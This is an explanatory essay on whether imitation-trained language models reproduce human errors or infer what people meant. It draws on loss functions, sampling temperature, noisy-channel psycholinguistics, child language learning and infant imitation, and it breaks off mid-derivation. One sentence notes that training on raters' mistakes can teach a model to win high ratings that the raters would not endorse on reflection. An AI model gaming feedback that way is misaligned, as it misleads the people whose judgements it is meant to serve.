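# Do imitation-trained models reproduce human errors or infer intended targets?

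## What is the difference between copying an error and recovering what was meant?

Imitation training builds an AI system, or model, by teaching it to predict records of what people did, such as web pages, chess games, computer code or the labels that workers attached to photographs. The person whose behaviour was recorded is the demonstrator. Roboticists, who may guide a robot arm through a task by hand, call the method behaviour cloning. It is more common than either name suggests. Arbital's *How common is imitation?*, an essay from a wiki on AI alignment, points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Language models fit the description too, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats predicting the next word of a text as behaviour cloning in which each word is an action.

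The human records used to train imitation models contain mistakes. People mistype, give away pieces at chess and tick the wrong box. In each case the result differs from the person's intended target, meaning what they were trying to say, do or choose. The training data contain only the result, so a model could reproduce the mistakes along with everything else, or it could come closer to the target than the data do.

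### How imitation training works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A chess model can do the same for moves, and a robot controller for movements. Training compares those probabilities with what the demonstrator did next, and adjusts the model to make the recorded choice more probable. The usual score is cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write for a model $\hat{p}$ and data drawn from a distribution $p$ as

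$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each recorded word. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a word is about 0.05 if the model assigned it a probability of 0.95, and about 3 if the model assigned it 0.05.

The formula favours predictions that match frequencies in the data, and it has no term for whether the recorded word was correct. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the relevant frequency as the number of times a string appears in the data followed by a particular token, divided by the number of times the string appears at all.

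Suppose a typist always means "the" but types "teh" 5% of the time. A model that matches the frequencies in this typist's pages gives "teh" a probability of 0.05. The 5% is invented, and it is high for a single slip. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,960 volunteers copied fifteen sentences each and left 1.17% of characters wrong on average. The fastest tenth left 0.71% wrong and the slowest tenth 1.78%, so the error rate depends a good deal on who is typing.

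A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes the adjustment as raising each probability to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is the temperature, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At $t = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and the typist's model produces "teh" 5% of the time. The rate is about 0.3% at $t = 0.5$ and nearly 19% at $t = 2$. As $t$ approaches zero, the most probable token gets practically all the probability, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes, and "teh" disappears. How many typos the same model produces therefore depends partly on a setting that the user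 or developer chooses after training.

The model's stage of training also matters. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of material to produce what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. A base model continues text, so given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on examples of good responses (still imitation, though of a hand-picked set), on human judgements of its outputs, and on rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding.

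Post-training makes error-copying harder to study. Kalai and colleagues expect base models to replicate factual errors from their data, and say post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also note that base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, while post-trained models may be less so. A chatbot that never types "teh" is therefore weak evidence about imitation, because its developers may have trained the habit out of it later.

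### Three things a model could do with "teh"

Suppose the training data come from many typists, some careful and some careless, who together type "teh" in 5% of their attempts at "the". A model could type "teh" 5% of the time regardless of context, always type "the", or type "teh" only where the surrounding text suggests a careless typist, for instance after a paragraph full of other slips.

A model that types "teh" a flat 5% of the time is copying the error. A model that always types "the" may be recovering the intended word, in some sense treating "teh" as a failed attempt at "the". It may also just be sampling at a lower temperature, which favors the more common spelling. For this typo, both explanations predict the same output.

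The context-dependent model is the easiest to overlook because counting typos does not reveal it. If half the text comes from typists who never slip and half from typists who slip 10% of the time, a model that adjusts to the typist will produce "teh" in 5% of cases overall, the same as the flat copier. Distinguishing the two models requires checking where the typos fall. There is good reason to expect a model to adjust to the typist, because training rewards accurate prediction and a model that can tell the two groups apart predicts both better.

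*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the idea on a small scale, using beliefs instead of typos. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from a made-up encyclopedia. Each article had one author, who believed one set of statements, another set, or both, even where the two conflicted. The articles carried no labels, but a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. This shows that next-word prediction can produce this kind of inference. Real writers don't fall into three clean types, so the result leaves open how much of this inference occurs in models of ordinary text. If it does occur there, a base model should make more typos after a sloppy opening than after a tidy one.

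### Reading flawed text and producing it

"Can the model cope with typos?" can be a question about input or about output. The input question is whether the model, given a sentence containing "teh", responds as if the word were "the". People do this all the time, and psycholinguists explain it as noisy-channel inference, which means working back from what someone produced to what they probably meant. The output question is whether a model trained on text that contains "teh" will type "teh" itself.

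Whether a model copies errors and whether it recovers what was meant are separate questions. A model could read "teh" correctly and still type it 5% of the time. Seeing the typo often in training would probably help the model understand it, but would certainly not make the model less likely to type it. A model could also write without errors and still have trouble understanding a misspelt request.

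*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle typos in their input. It gave them dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". The study kept only the definitions that each model got right, then inserted a stray letter or digit into an important word. With one such typo, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 still answered 86% correctly and the largest 95%, so these fairly small models usually recovered what was meant. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) used more realistic slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and these also lowered the performance of 18 openly available models.

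*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) examined text generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found far fewer typos than in comparable human text. Of the 754 typos it did find, 706 were errors of spacing or punctuation and only 48 were misspelt words. The suggested explanation is that people type one character at a time and can slip at each one, whereas GPT-2 produces whole chunks of words. A model can therefore produce text with few typos without inferring what the original typists meant.

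### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The typist's slip is an easy case because it is rare and has no pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for researchers who label texts, makes the standard distinction between random and systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item and does not push the results in any one direction. Systematic error departs from the truth consistently, as when a labeller always scores a certain kind of text too high.

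When a model learns from many people, whether it copies an error depends on how many of them share it. If one person always misspells "receive" but nearly everyone else spells it correctly, that person's habit has about as little effect on the model as a random slip. But when most people make the same mistake in the same situation, more data will only reinforce it.

Suppose 60% of the writers in some collection spell "minuscule" as "miniscule". A model that matches frequencies will misspell the word 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature, which got rid of "teh", makes this misspelling more common. It rises to about 69% at $t = 0.5$, and near zero the model produces nothing else. Here the two explanations for always typing "the" lead to different results. A method that picks the most common answer gets this word wrong every time, while a method that infers what the writers meant might still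 get it right if it has other evidence, such as a dictionary elsewhere in the data.

False beliefs can behave like the misspelling. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested language models on 817 questions, and the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully. Its false answers often matched popular misconceptions. Those models are long out of date, but the problem of widely shared errors is general, and much of the technical work on mislabelled data has avoided it. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), methods for handling such data often assume that labels flip at random, or at a fixed rate for each category, because researchers poorly understand the real causes of labelling errors.

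### Was there something meant?

So far the intended target has been obvious. Anyone who typed "teh" would agree at once that it was a slip. Some physical demonstrations are nearly as clear. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a person teaches a robot arm to hit a hockey puck and sometimes hits it off-centre. The method considers all the motions within a certain distance of the one the person made, and looks for a simple, consistent policy that could explain the whole set of demonstrations. The robot then learns to hit the puck properly. The designers have to supply that distance, which is a crude error model, an assumption about how far people's actions tend to stray from their intentions.

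A chess blunder has two possible intended targets, and they call for different models. Unless a finger slipped, the player meant to make exactly that move, but also meant to win, or at least to play well, and the move failed at that. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a chess program built to predict the move people would really play. Its nine versions were trained on players of different strengths, and each predicted best near the level it had learned from. Leaving out the blunders would have made Maia worse at this task. Its successor, described in *Maia-2* (2024), was built partly with teaching tools in mind, which depend on understanding people's mistakes. *Maia-2* also reports that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, since players are trying to avoid them and the failures are more random. That fits the idea of a target behind the moves. But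 a beginner may never have considered the better move, so recovering it means supplying knowledge the beginner did not have.

Moral judgements may not have a single target. If seven of ten people label a joke acceptable and three label it offensive, treating the three as noise, like the typo "teh", assumes that the question has one right answer and that the majority found it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes a growing body of research that rejects this assumption for many labelling tasks, because people bring different values and experiences to them. On that view, a model that always gives the majority's answer omits a real disagreement in the data. Some moral judgements may still be mistaken, by the judge's own standards or by some better one, but someone has to specify which standard applies, because the labels alone don't determine it.

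These distinctions affect whether imitation limits a model to human quality. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people probably cannot alone produce superhuman ability on many important tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes that imitation sets such a limit, on the grounds that developers train on the writing of almost everyone and no single person has that breadth. Dropping its demonstrators' errors would be one way for a model to outperform them. The same distinctions affect whether a model can learn what people want from human feedback. Raters make mistakes too, and if training copies those mistakes, the model learns to get high ratings even where the raters, on reflection, would have wanted something else.

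## How do people recover what was meant from flawed language?

Many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" conclude that the daughter received a candle. The sentence literally means that the mother gave the daughter to the candle. Psycholinguists call this nonliteral interpretation, in which a reader understands a sentence as if it were a similar but more plausible one. Readers often do this without noticing anything odd.

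The noisy-channel account treats this as a sensible inference. The name comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which a message passes through a channel that may corrupt it, such as a crackling telephone line. In conversation, the corruption can come from a slip of the tongue, a typing mistake, background noise or the listener's inattention. The account is useful beyond psycholinguistics because it specifies what anyone would need to know to recover an intended target from a flawed record.

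### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a reader perceives a sentence $s_p$ and considers whether the writer intended some sentence $s_i$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i)\,P(s_p \mid s_i)$$

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability that someone would intend $s_i$. It depends on what tends to happen in the world and on which constructions are common in the language. The second term is the error model, the probability that an intended $s_i$ would be produced or perceived as $s_p$. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities on the left are found by multiplying the two terms for each candidate sentence and rescaling the results to add up to one.

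For the candle sentence, suppose there are only two candidate meanings, with invented probabilities. The literal meaning has a prior of 0.001, since mothers hardly ever give daughters to candles, and the plausible meaning has a prior of 0.999. A writer who intends the literal meaning will almost certainly produce the sentence, so its second term is about 1. A writer who intends "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" produces it only by dropping "to", which has a probability of 0.001. The products are 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for the literal meaning and 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999 for the plausible one. The two meanings are about equally likely because the literal meaning is about as improbable as the dropped word.

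"The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is just as absurd, but here the slip would be an extra "to". If that slip has a probability of only 0.0006, the nonliteral share falls to about 37%.

| Situation | Prior of the literal meaning | Chance of the slip | Nonliteral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing "to" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| An extra "to" | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 37% |
| Two independent slips needed | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |
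| A missing "to" from a careless writer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 75% |
| A missing "to" from someone who often means odd things | 0.01 | 0.001 | 9% |

Any particular extra word is a less likely slip than any particular missing one, because a writer can only drop one of the few words in the sentence but could insert any word in the language. Psychologists call this the size principle.

### What readers answer

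Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether people behave in these ways. Participants read grammatical but sometimes absurd sentences and answered a yes-or-no question about each. For "The mother gave the candle the daughter", the question was whether the daughter received something, and a participant who answered "yes" had interpreted the sentence nonliterally.

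According to the summary in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025), about 50% of answers were literal for absurd sentences of this kind, which have two objects and no "to", and about 60% were literal for absurd sentences with "to". Plausible versions of the same sentences got nearly 100% correct answers, so careless reading alone does not explain the difference. The percentages resemble those in the first two rows of the table, but this is weak support for the formula because nobody measured the slip rates that go into it. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence.

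Absurd active and passive sentences, such as "The girl was kicked by the ball", produced very few nonliteral readings. Getting from that sentence to "The girl kicked the ball" takes two deletions, and two slips together are improbable under the formula. Gibson and colleagues also varied the surrounding sentences. Participants gave more nonliteral readings when half of the filler sentences were ungrammatical ("A legislator lied to the consultant a new bill"), as they should if they had come to expect errors. Increasing the share of absurd sentences led to more literal readings, which would follow if participants had come to expect absurd meanings.

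Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, note that some participants in such experiments mostly choose the literal reading and others mostly the inferred one, so an average of 50% does not mean that each reader was undecided. The formula does not specify how a person gets from probabilities to an answer. Bader and Meng describe the comprehender as settling on the most probable sentence, in which case a small difference in probability would decide the answer. Other researchers assume that people choose each reading roughly in proportion to its probability. The temperature setting in a language model controls the same choice between taking the most probable option and sampling in proportion to probability.

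### Correcting sentences that had nothing wrong with them

People who use noisy-channel inference may misunderstand someone who really means something unusual, or who says something ordinary in an unusual way.

Word order alone can cause this. Gibson and colleagues found that people interpreted "The table jumped onto the cat" nonliterally 5.9% of the time, but "Onto the cat jumped the table" 15.2% of the time. The two sentences are equally absurd and need the same repair, so the rates probably differ because English speakers seldom use the second construction.

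Poliak, in *It's not What You Say but How You Say It*, used plausible sentences instead of absurd ones, partly out of concern that people in an experiment full of nonsense may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Russian marks who did what with word endings, so a speaker can put the object first and say "Selena-[object] hugged William-[subject]", meaning that William hugged Selena. The sentence is natural, unambiguous and plausible, but in a Russian corpus about 84% of comparable clauses put the subject first and only 9% use this order. Participants in two experiments often misinterpreted such sentences by assuming, as is usually correct, that the subject came first. They did so more often when the sentence differed from its subject-first counterpart by fewer letters.

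The first formal model of this process dealt with grammatical sentences too. Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, considered "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Many readers first think that the man hunted the deer, then reach "ran" and discover that the deer is the subject of a new clause. In earlier experiments, people who had finished reading often said both that the man hunted the deer and that the deer ran into the woods. No grammatical analysis of the sentence allows both, but adding one short word gives "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", which does.

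Levy combined a small grammar, whose probabilities were estimated from a corpus of American English, with an error model in which a slip becomes exponentially less likely with each additional letter changed. For 22 sets of sentences like this one, Levy looked at the 100 most probable analyses. More of them had the man hunting the deer when the sentence was ambiguous than when a comma after "hunted" prevented that reading. The difference held over a wide range of assumed error rates.

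The same reasoning led Levy to a prediction about eye movements. In "The coach smiled at the player tossed the frisbee", someone tossed the frisbee to the player, but most readers stumble on "tossed" because they want the player to be doing the tossing. If "at" had been "as" or "and", the player would be. So on reaching "tossed", a reader who allows for errors should become less certain of having read "at" correctly. Levy measured the size of that change as

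$$D = \sum_{w} P_i(w)\,\log\frac{P_i(w)}{P_{i-1}(w)}$$

where $w$ ranges over the possible earlier words, $P_{i-1}$ is the reader's belief about them before word $i$, and $P_i$ is the belief afterwards. If the new word leaves those beliefs alone, $D$ is zero. A large value is a good reason to look back.

Levy et al. (2009) tested this by tracking readers' eyes. Readers slowed down at "tossed" and often looked back when the earlier word was "at". Both happened much less when the earlier word was "toward", which does not resemble any word that would make "tossed" easier to interpret. The result became standard evidence that readers keep some doubt about words they have already read. It now seems doubtful, because Cutter, Filik and Paterson (2022) repeated the experiment with more readers and found evidence against the effect.

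Recordings of brain activity also support this. The sentence "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote" almost certainly contains a slip for "anecdote". A word that does not fit its context normally produces a large electrical response, called the N400, within about half a second. Poliak describes a 2021 experiment by Ryskin and colleagues in which words like "antidote" produced a smaller N400 than a hopelessly wrong word would, followed by a larger P600, a later response associated with repair. Readers seemed to be processing the meaning of the intended word.

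### Learning which errors a source makes

The worked example assumed an error model, but real readers have to form their own, and different people make different mistakes. Russian speakers of English tend to leave out "the" and "a", for instance, while French speakers may put adjectives after nouns. A listener who notices a speaker's mistakes could expect more errors of every kind, or could learn which kinds to expect.

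*Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment* (Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment with 293 people and a repeat with 880. Participants retyped 95 sentences presented as transcripts of someone's speech, changing any sentence they thought differed from what the speaker had intended. Depending on their group, 20 of the sentences had missing words ("in the nick time"), extra words, swapped words ("in the time of nick") or a mixture of these errors, except in one group that saw no planted errors. The researchers examined how participants handled absurd sentences such as "The bat swung the player", which a reader can repair by swapping the nouns or by adding words to make "The bat was swung by the player".

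Participants who had seen sentences with swapped words corrected errors by swapping words more often than those who had seen the mixture. Participants who had seen sentences with missing words added words more often, though the difference was clear only in the larger experiment. The main analysis found no reliable effect for extra words, possibly because people rarely suspect an extra word. In the larger experiment, seeing extra words unexpectedly made people more inclined to suspect missing ones. Ryskin and colleagues speculate that participants blamed both extra and missing words on a careless typist, and swapped words on the speaker.

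These participants had about twenty examples to learn from. Over a lifetime, people might learn much more exact error rates, and *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* (Qian and Levy, 2026) provides good evidence that they do. Qian and Levy asked people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed", which can be repaired by changing either "are" to "is" or "gift" to "gifts".

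In experiments where people have to produce such sentences, they get the verb wrong more often than the noun. The verb is therefore the more likely error, even though changing the noun to "gifts" is the smallest repair, at a single letter. The error rate also depends on the surrounding words. When a singular subject was followed by a plural noun, as in "the gift for the kids", people made errors 7.6% of the time in one experiment and about 25% in another. With two singular nouns, the rate was below 1% in both.

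The corrections followed these production errors much more closely than they followed the size of the edit. Across 56 sentence frames, 99 participants in one study and 120 in another mostly changed the verb, and the error rates implied by their choices broadly matched the real ones. Participants also considered plausibility. "The rug under the chairs are handmade" is almost certainly about one rug, so there is even more reason to change the verb. A model that used both the prior and context-dependent error rates predicted the corrections better than versions that lacked either.

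The match was less exact for the prior. To fit the data, Qian and Levy had to raise the prior probabilities to a power of about 4, whereas a perfectly calibrated reader would need a power of 1. People may rely too heavily on plausibility, or the study may have used poor estimates of plausibility, which came from only 14 people's ratings. Taking the prior from GPT-2 instead gave a power of about 0.56, which suggests that the way plausibility was measured is at least part of the problem.

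How people acquire such accurate error models is unknown. They might remember the errors they come across. Qian and Levy also suggest that people might simulate their own speech and see where it goes wrong, which could let them anticipate an error without having met many examples of it.

### Adjusting to the speaker

Listeners expect more errors from a speaker with a foreign accent, even before the speaker has made one. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, played people absurd sentences in either native English or a strong foreign accent. Listeners more often inferred a plausible meaning when the speaker had the foreign accent. The effect appeared when one edit would repair the sentence, but not for active and passive sentences, which need two edits.

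Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review this experiment along with several that recorded brain activity. In one, Dutch listeners heard a noun with the wrong form of "the", a mistake foreigners often make. It produced a P600 when a native speaker made it but not when a speaker with a Turkish accent did. In another, Spanish listeners heard British speakers of Spanish use an article of the wrong gender, which English speakers often do, or a plural article with a singular noun, which they seldom do. Only the rarer mistake produced a P600, and it came later than for a native speaker. Listeners seem not to repair errors they expect.

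Wu and Cai's own contribution is a model in which the listener holds three beliefs about the speaker. *Identity* covers things like age and dialect, which affect both what the speaker is likely to mean and which words they use for it: "bonnet" is part of a car to a British speaker and a hat to an American. *Fidelity*, written $\Phi$, is how reliably the speaker's words match their meaning. *Knowledge* is how well the speaker understands the subject. The error model becomes

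$$P(u \mid m) = \Phi\,N(u;\,c(m),\,\sigma^2) + (1-\Phi)\,\mathrm{Uniform}(u)$$

Here $m$ is the message, $u$ the utterance and $c(m)$ the speaker's usual way of expressing that message. With probability $\Phi$ the utterance is close to the usual form, following a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and otherwise it could be anything. In one illustration, the heard words favour the literal message by about 70 to 1 when fidelity is 0.92. At 0.18 they favour it by only about 4 to 1, so a listener can infer a different message if it is moderately more plausible.

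These are illustrations, not measurements, but separating fidelity from knowledge is still useful because the two call for different responses. If an experienced doctor speaks broken English, a listener should doubt the words but still expect sound medical judgment. A fluent first-year medical student who says something medically absurd may well mean it, and correcting the sentence to something sensible would raise the same problem as correcting a beginner's chess blunder.

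An error model can also reflect the listener's own difficulties. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran tested 28 people whose strokes had caused aphasia, a language impairment. These participants were more likely than healthy ones to interpret absurd sentences as plausible, even after the analysis accounted for their guessing more often. One explanation is that they have learned to expect errors, perhaps because they often mishear or misread. Researchers used to take the same behaviour as a sign that these patients had lost their knowledge of grammar.

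### Is it really inference?

Some researchers don't accept that nonliteral readings come from weighing probabilities. The main rival explanation is the "good-enough" account, associated with the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira. It holds that people save effort by forming a quick, rough interpretation that is usually adequate, and that they keep it even when later words contradict it. On this account, people misread "The dog was bitten by the man" because dogs usually do the biting and a full grammatical analysis takes effort. The deer sentence was originally evidence for this account, under which readers keep their early impression that the man hunted the deer.

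People may instead understand the sentence correctly and make their mistake afterwards, while answering the question, as Bader and Meng argued in earlier work. If so, many of the experiments measure how people answer comprehension questions more than how they read. The "antidote" recordings count against this as a complete explanation, because the unusual brain responses came during reading. Still, a brain response is indirect evidence of what someone took a sentence to mean.

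Qian and Levy found that people's preference for correcting the verb varied with the plausibility of each alternative and with real error rates. These results fit poorly with a simple good-enough account, in which people correct the verb because they keep their first impression of the subject, and so should prefer verb corrections about equally in every sentence. A more flexible good-enough account could include plausibility, as Qian and Levy acknowledge, but it would then need something very like a prior.

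The two accounts may also be compatible. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, point out that the noisy-channel model describes which answer a sensible reader would reach, with little detail about how. People could reach that answer through quick, rough processing. The paper studies sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one asks what it compares. In data from 494 participants, estimates of the noisy-channel probabilities predicted how acceptable different versions sounded, including a previously unexplained difference between "than I have" and "than the teacher has".

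#### Which swaps will a reader consider?

Bader and Meng's 2025 study shows that the details of the error model matter a great deal. In English, it is hard to tell whether readers imagine swapped nouns or swapped grammatical words, because "the" is the same for subject and object. In German, masculine nouns take *der* as subjects and *den* as objects. So "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" ("The bone ate the dachshund") could come from a sensible sentence by swapping either the two nouns or the two articles.

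In the first four experiments, which used yes-or-no questions, participants often gave nonliteral readings of absurd sentences that put the object first, like this example, but seldom of those that put the subject first. Swapping the nouns would repair both kinds. Swapping the articles would too, but it would also turn an object-first sentence into a subject-first one, which is nearly seven times as common in German. Bader and Meng conclude that readers consider swapped articles but not swapped nouns, and only when the swap produces a more common kind of sentence.

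In the fifth experiment, participants had to correct the sentences, and they swapped nouns freely. Ryskin and colleagues had found the same in English, where swapping was the most common repair, at 54% of responses. Yet in the question-answering experiments, readers almost never treated "The ball kicked the girl" as a swap. Bader and Meng explain this difference by a change in the prior. Participants asked to correct a sentence may infer that the writer did not mean what it says, so even an unlikely slip becomes the best explanation. This account is reasonable, but it also means that an error model inferred from corrections may not describe what people do when they are only reading.

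#### Building the model

Until recently, most noisy-channel studies compared a few alternatives that the researchers had written by hand. *A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing* (Clark, Vigly and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates its own alternatives. GPT-2 provides the prior by predicting each intended word from the ones before it. Under a separate error model, the writer can produce a word correctly, skip it, insert a stray one, or replace it with a word that looks similar, means something similar or has a different ending. The program reads one word at a time and keeps 64 guesses about what the writer intended and which errors occurred.

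Because the program keeps only 64 guesses about what the writer meant, it may discard the right one too early. In "The fires were quickly pumped up by the mechanic", "fires" seems fine until "pumped up", and by then the program may have dropped the guess that the writer meant "tires". It therefore occasionally goes back and proposes changes to earlier words, much as a reader might look back.

On the sentences from the 2013 experiment, the program gave almost entirely literal readings of the plausible versions and more nonliteral readings of the absurd ones, especially where a word seemed to be missing. This difference between missing and extra words was not programmed in, but arose because an extra word could be any of so many words. On sentences like the one about the gift, the program's tendency to change the verb correlated with people's at 0.48. Two halves of the human data correlated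 with each other at 0.83, so the program fails to capture much of what people do. It also cannot represent swapped words, which the German and English experiments suggest people sometimes consider.

A model trained to predict text was enough for the prior, but the researchers supplied the error model and the procedure for working backwards to the intended sentence. The design therefore doesn't test whether language models do something equivalent on their own when given such sentences.

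Two eye-movement studies also suggest that prediction is only part of reading. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026) tracked 368 people reading difficult sentences and compared their eye movements with word probabilities from hundreds of language models. The probabilities could account for how people moved forward through a sentence, but not for when they went back to reread. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (2026) asked readers to report errors like "the gift are". When readers reported no error, they slowed only slightly, about as much as they would for an unexpected word. When they did report one, their reading was disrupted much more and they looked back more. Both results fit the idea that people predict as they read and do further processing when they notice a problem, but they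 don't establish that this processing is noisy-channel inference.

### Learning a language from people who make mistakes

The readers discussed so far already knew the language and had to repair a single sentence. A child has to learn the language itself from examples that include errors, which is harder and closer to what a model does in training. A child who copies the examples faithfully will also reproduce the errors.

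*When learners surpass their models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004) describes the best-known case, a deaf boy called Simon. His parents, who were also deaf, had learned American Sign Language only in their teens and, like many late learners, used its grammar inconsistently. They were his only source of the language. When Simon was seven, Singleton and Newport tested him and his parents on verbs of motion, in which parts of the sign show how and where something moves. His parents produced the right movement roughly 70% of the time. Simon did so nearly 90% of the time, about as well as children whose parents had signed from birth.

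Simon did less well with certain handshapes, which his parents got wrong about half the time. This suggests that he was picking up their most common form and using it more consistently than they did. The strategy worked when that form was correct, but could not help when no form had a clear majority. He did not need to know that the rarer forms were mistakes, and if his parents had usually made the same mistake, the strategy would have reinforced it. The process resembles sampling from a language model at a low temperature.

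A single child cannot show whether this is typical. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught people a small invented language in which a short word like "the" appeared with nouns only some of the time, unpredictably. Adults mostly reproduced the inconsistency. If the word appeared with 60% of the nouns they heard, they used it with about 60% of their own. Children of about six were much more likely to impose a rule.

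Some children made it a rule to use the little word every time, but others never used it, or used it only in certain positions. A child who drops a word that speakers used 60% of the time has made the language more regular without recovering anything the speakers intended. There was nothing to recover, because the experimenters had made the variation random. Regularising therefore needs another explanation. Children may have trouble remembering and retrieving many competing forms, and so use the easiest one.

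Adults can also regularise if the input is messy enough. In a later study, *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), Hudson Kam and Newport kept one main form at 60% and divided the rest among up to sixteen alternatives. As the number of alternatives grew, adults used the main form well over 60% of the time. Adults may also change a language in ways that make it more useful. Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport (2012) gave learners an invented language that marked the object of a sentence only some of the time. The learners shifted the marking towards sentences where a listener might otherwise confuse subject and object. So "children regularise, adults match" is a fair summary of the simplest experiments, but it doesn't always hold.

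### Copying what someone was trying to do

Language learners could improve on their input by favouring common forms, but frequency cannot explain why infants sometimes perform an action they have never seen anyone complete.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the intentions of others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do things with unfamiliar objects. In one demonstration, the adult tried to pull a small dumbbell apart, but a hand slipped off each time. When given the dumbbell, most infants pulled it apart. Across five objects, they completed the intended action about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed, and far more often than infants who had seen no such attempt. Infants who watched a mechanical device make the same slipping movements were about one-sixth as likely to pull the dumbbell apart as those who watched the adult.

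Copying the adult exactly would have produced another failure, so Meltzoff took the result as evidence that infants understand what people intend. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) questioned this, finding that infants also completed the actions after seeing only the objects' starting and finishing positions, or after seeing the relevant parts close together. The adult's failed attempt might therefore have drawn infants' attention to what the object could do, without their needing to think about the adult's mind. The result with the mechanical device is hard to explain this way, though infants may simply pay less attention to a machine.

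In another experiment on intention (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform two actions on a toy, which then lit up or moved. The adult said "There!" after one action and "Whoops!" after the other. The infants copied the "There!" actions about twice as often. Both kinds of action had equally interesting results, so the adult's voice must have helped the infants decide which to leave out.

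Older children, however, copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box. Some of the steps, such as poking a stick into a hole in the top, had no effect. Both species copied these steps when the box was opaque and they couldn't see that the steps were useless. When the box was transparent and the stick visibly touched nothing relevant, the chimpanzees mostly skipped those steps, but the children still performed them.

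Children's tendency to copy unnecessary actions is hard to train away. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) first trained children to point out which of an adult's actions were silly and unnecessary, and praised them for getting it right. The children still copied needless actions on new objects, even after the experimenters told them to do only what they had to. Lyons and colleagues argue that when children see an adult do something deliberately, they automatically assume it plays a part in making the object work. Others think children are learning how things are done in their community, or trying to be like the adult.

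Over-imitation and completing a failed action could both come from attention to what the adult meant to do, even though they look like opposites. The adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell by accident, but the adult poked the stick into the box on purpose. A child who copies deliberate actions and ignores accidents will correct the slip and keep the useless poke. The poke is like a chess blunder in that the adult meant to do it but it didn't help achieve the goal.

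## What does training on flawed human data reward?

An infant who pulls the dumbbell apart after watching an adult try and fail to do so has improved on the demonstration. In imitation training, the same behaviour would raise a model's loss, because the loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to what the demonstrator did, even if that was a mistake.

### Why the lowest loss includes the errors

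Consider again the typist who always means "the" but types "teh" 5% of the time. If a model gives "teh" a probability of $q$ and "the" the rest, its average loss on this word is

$$-0.95\ln(1-q) - 0.05\ln q$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.199, when $q = 0.05$. It rises to 0.215 if the model gives the typo a probability of 10%, and to 0.240 if it gives 1%. A model that gave "teh" zero probability would have an infinite loss the first time the typo appeared.

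The same holds for any number of possible outputs. For a given context, let $p(x)$ be how often output $x$ comes next in the data, and $q(x)$ the probability the model gives it. The loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

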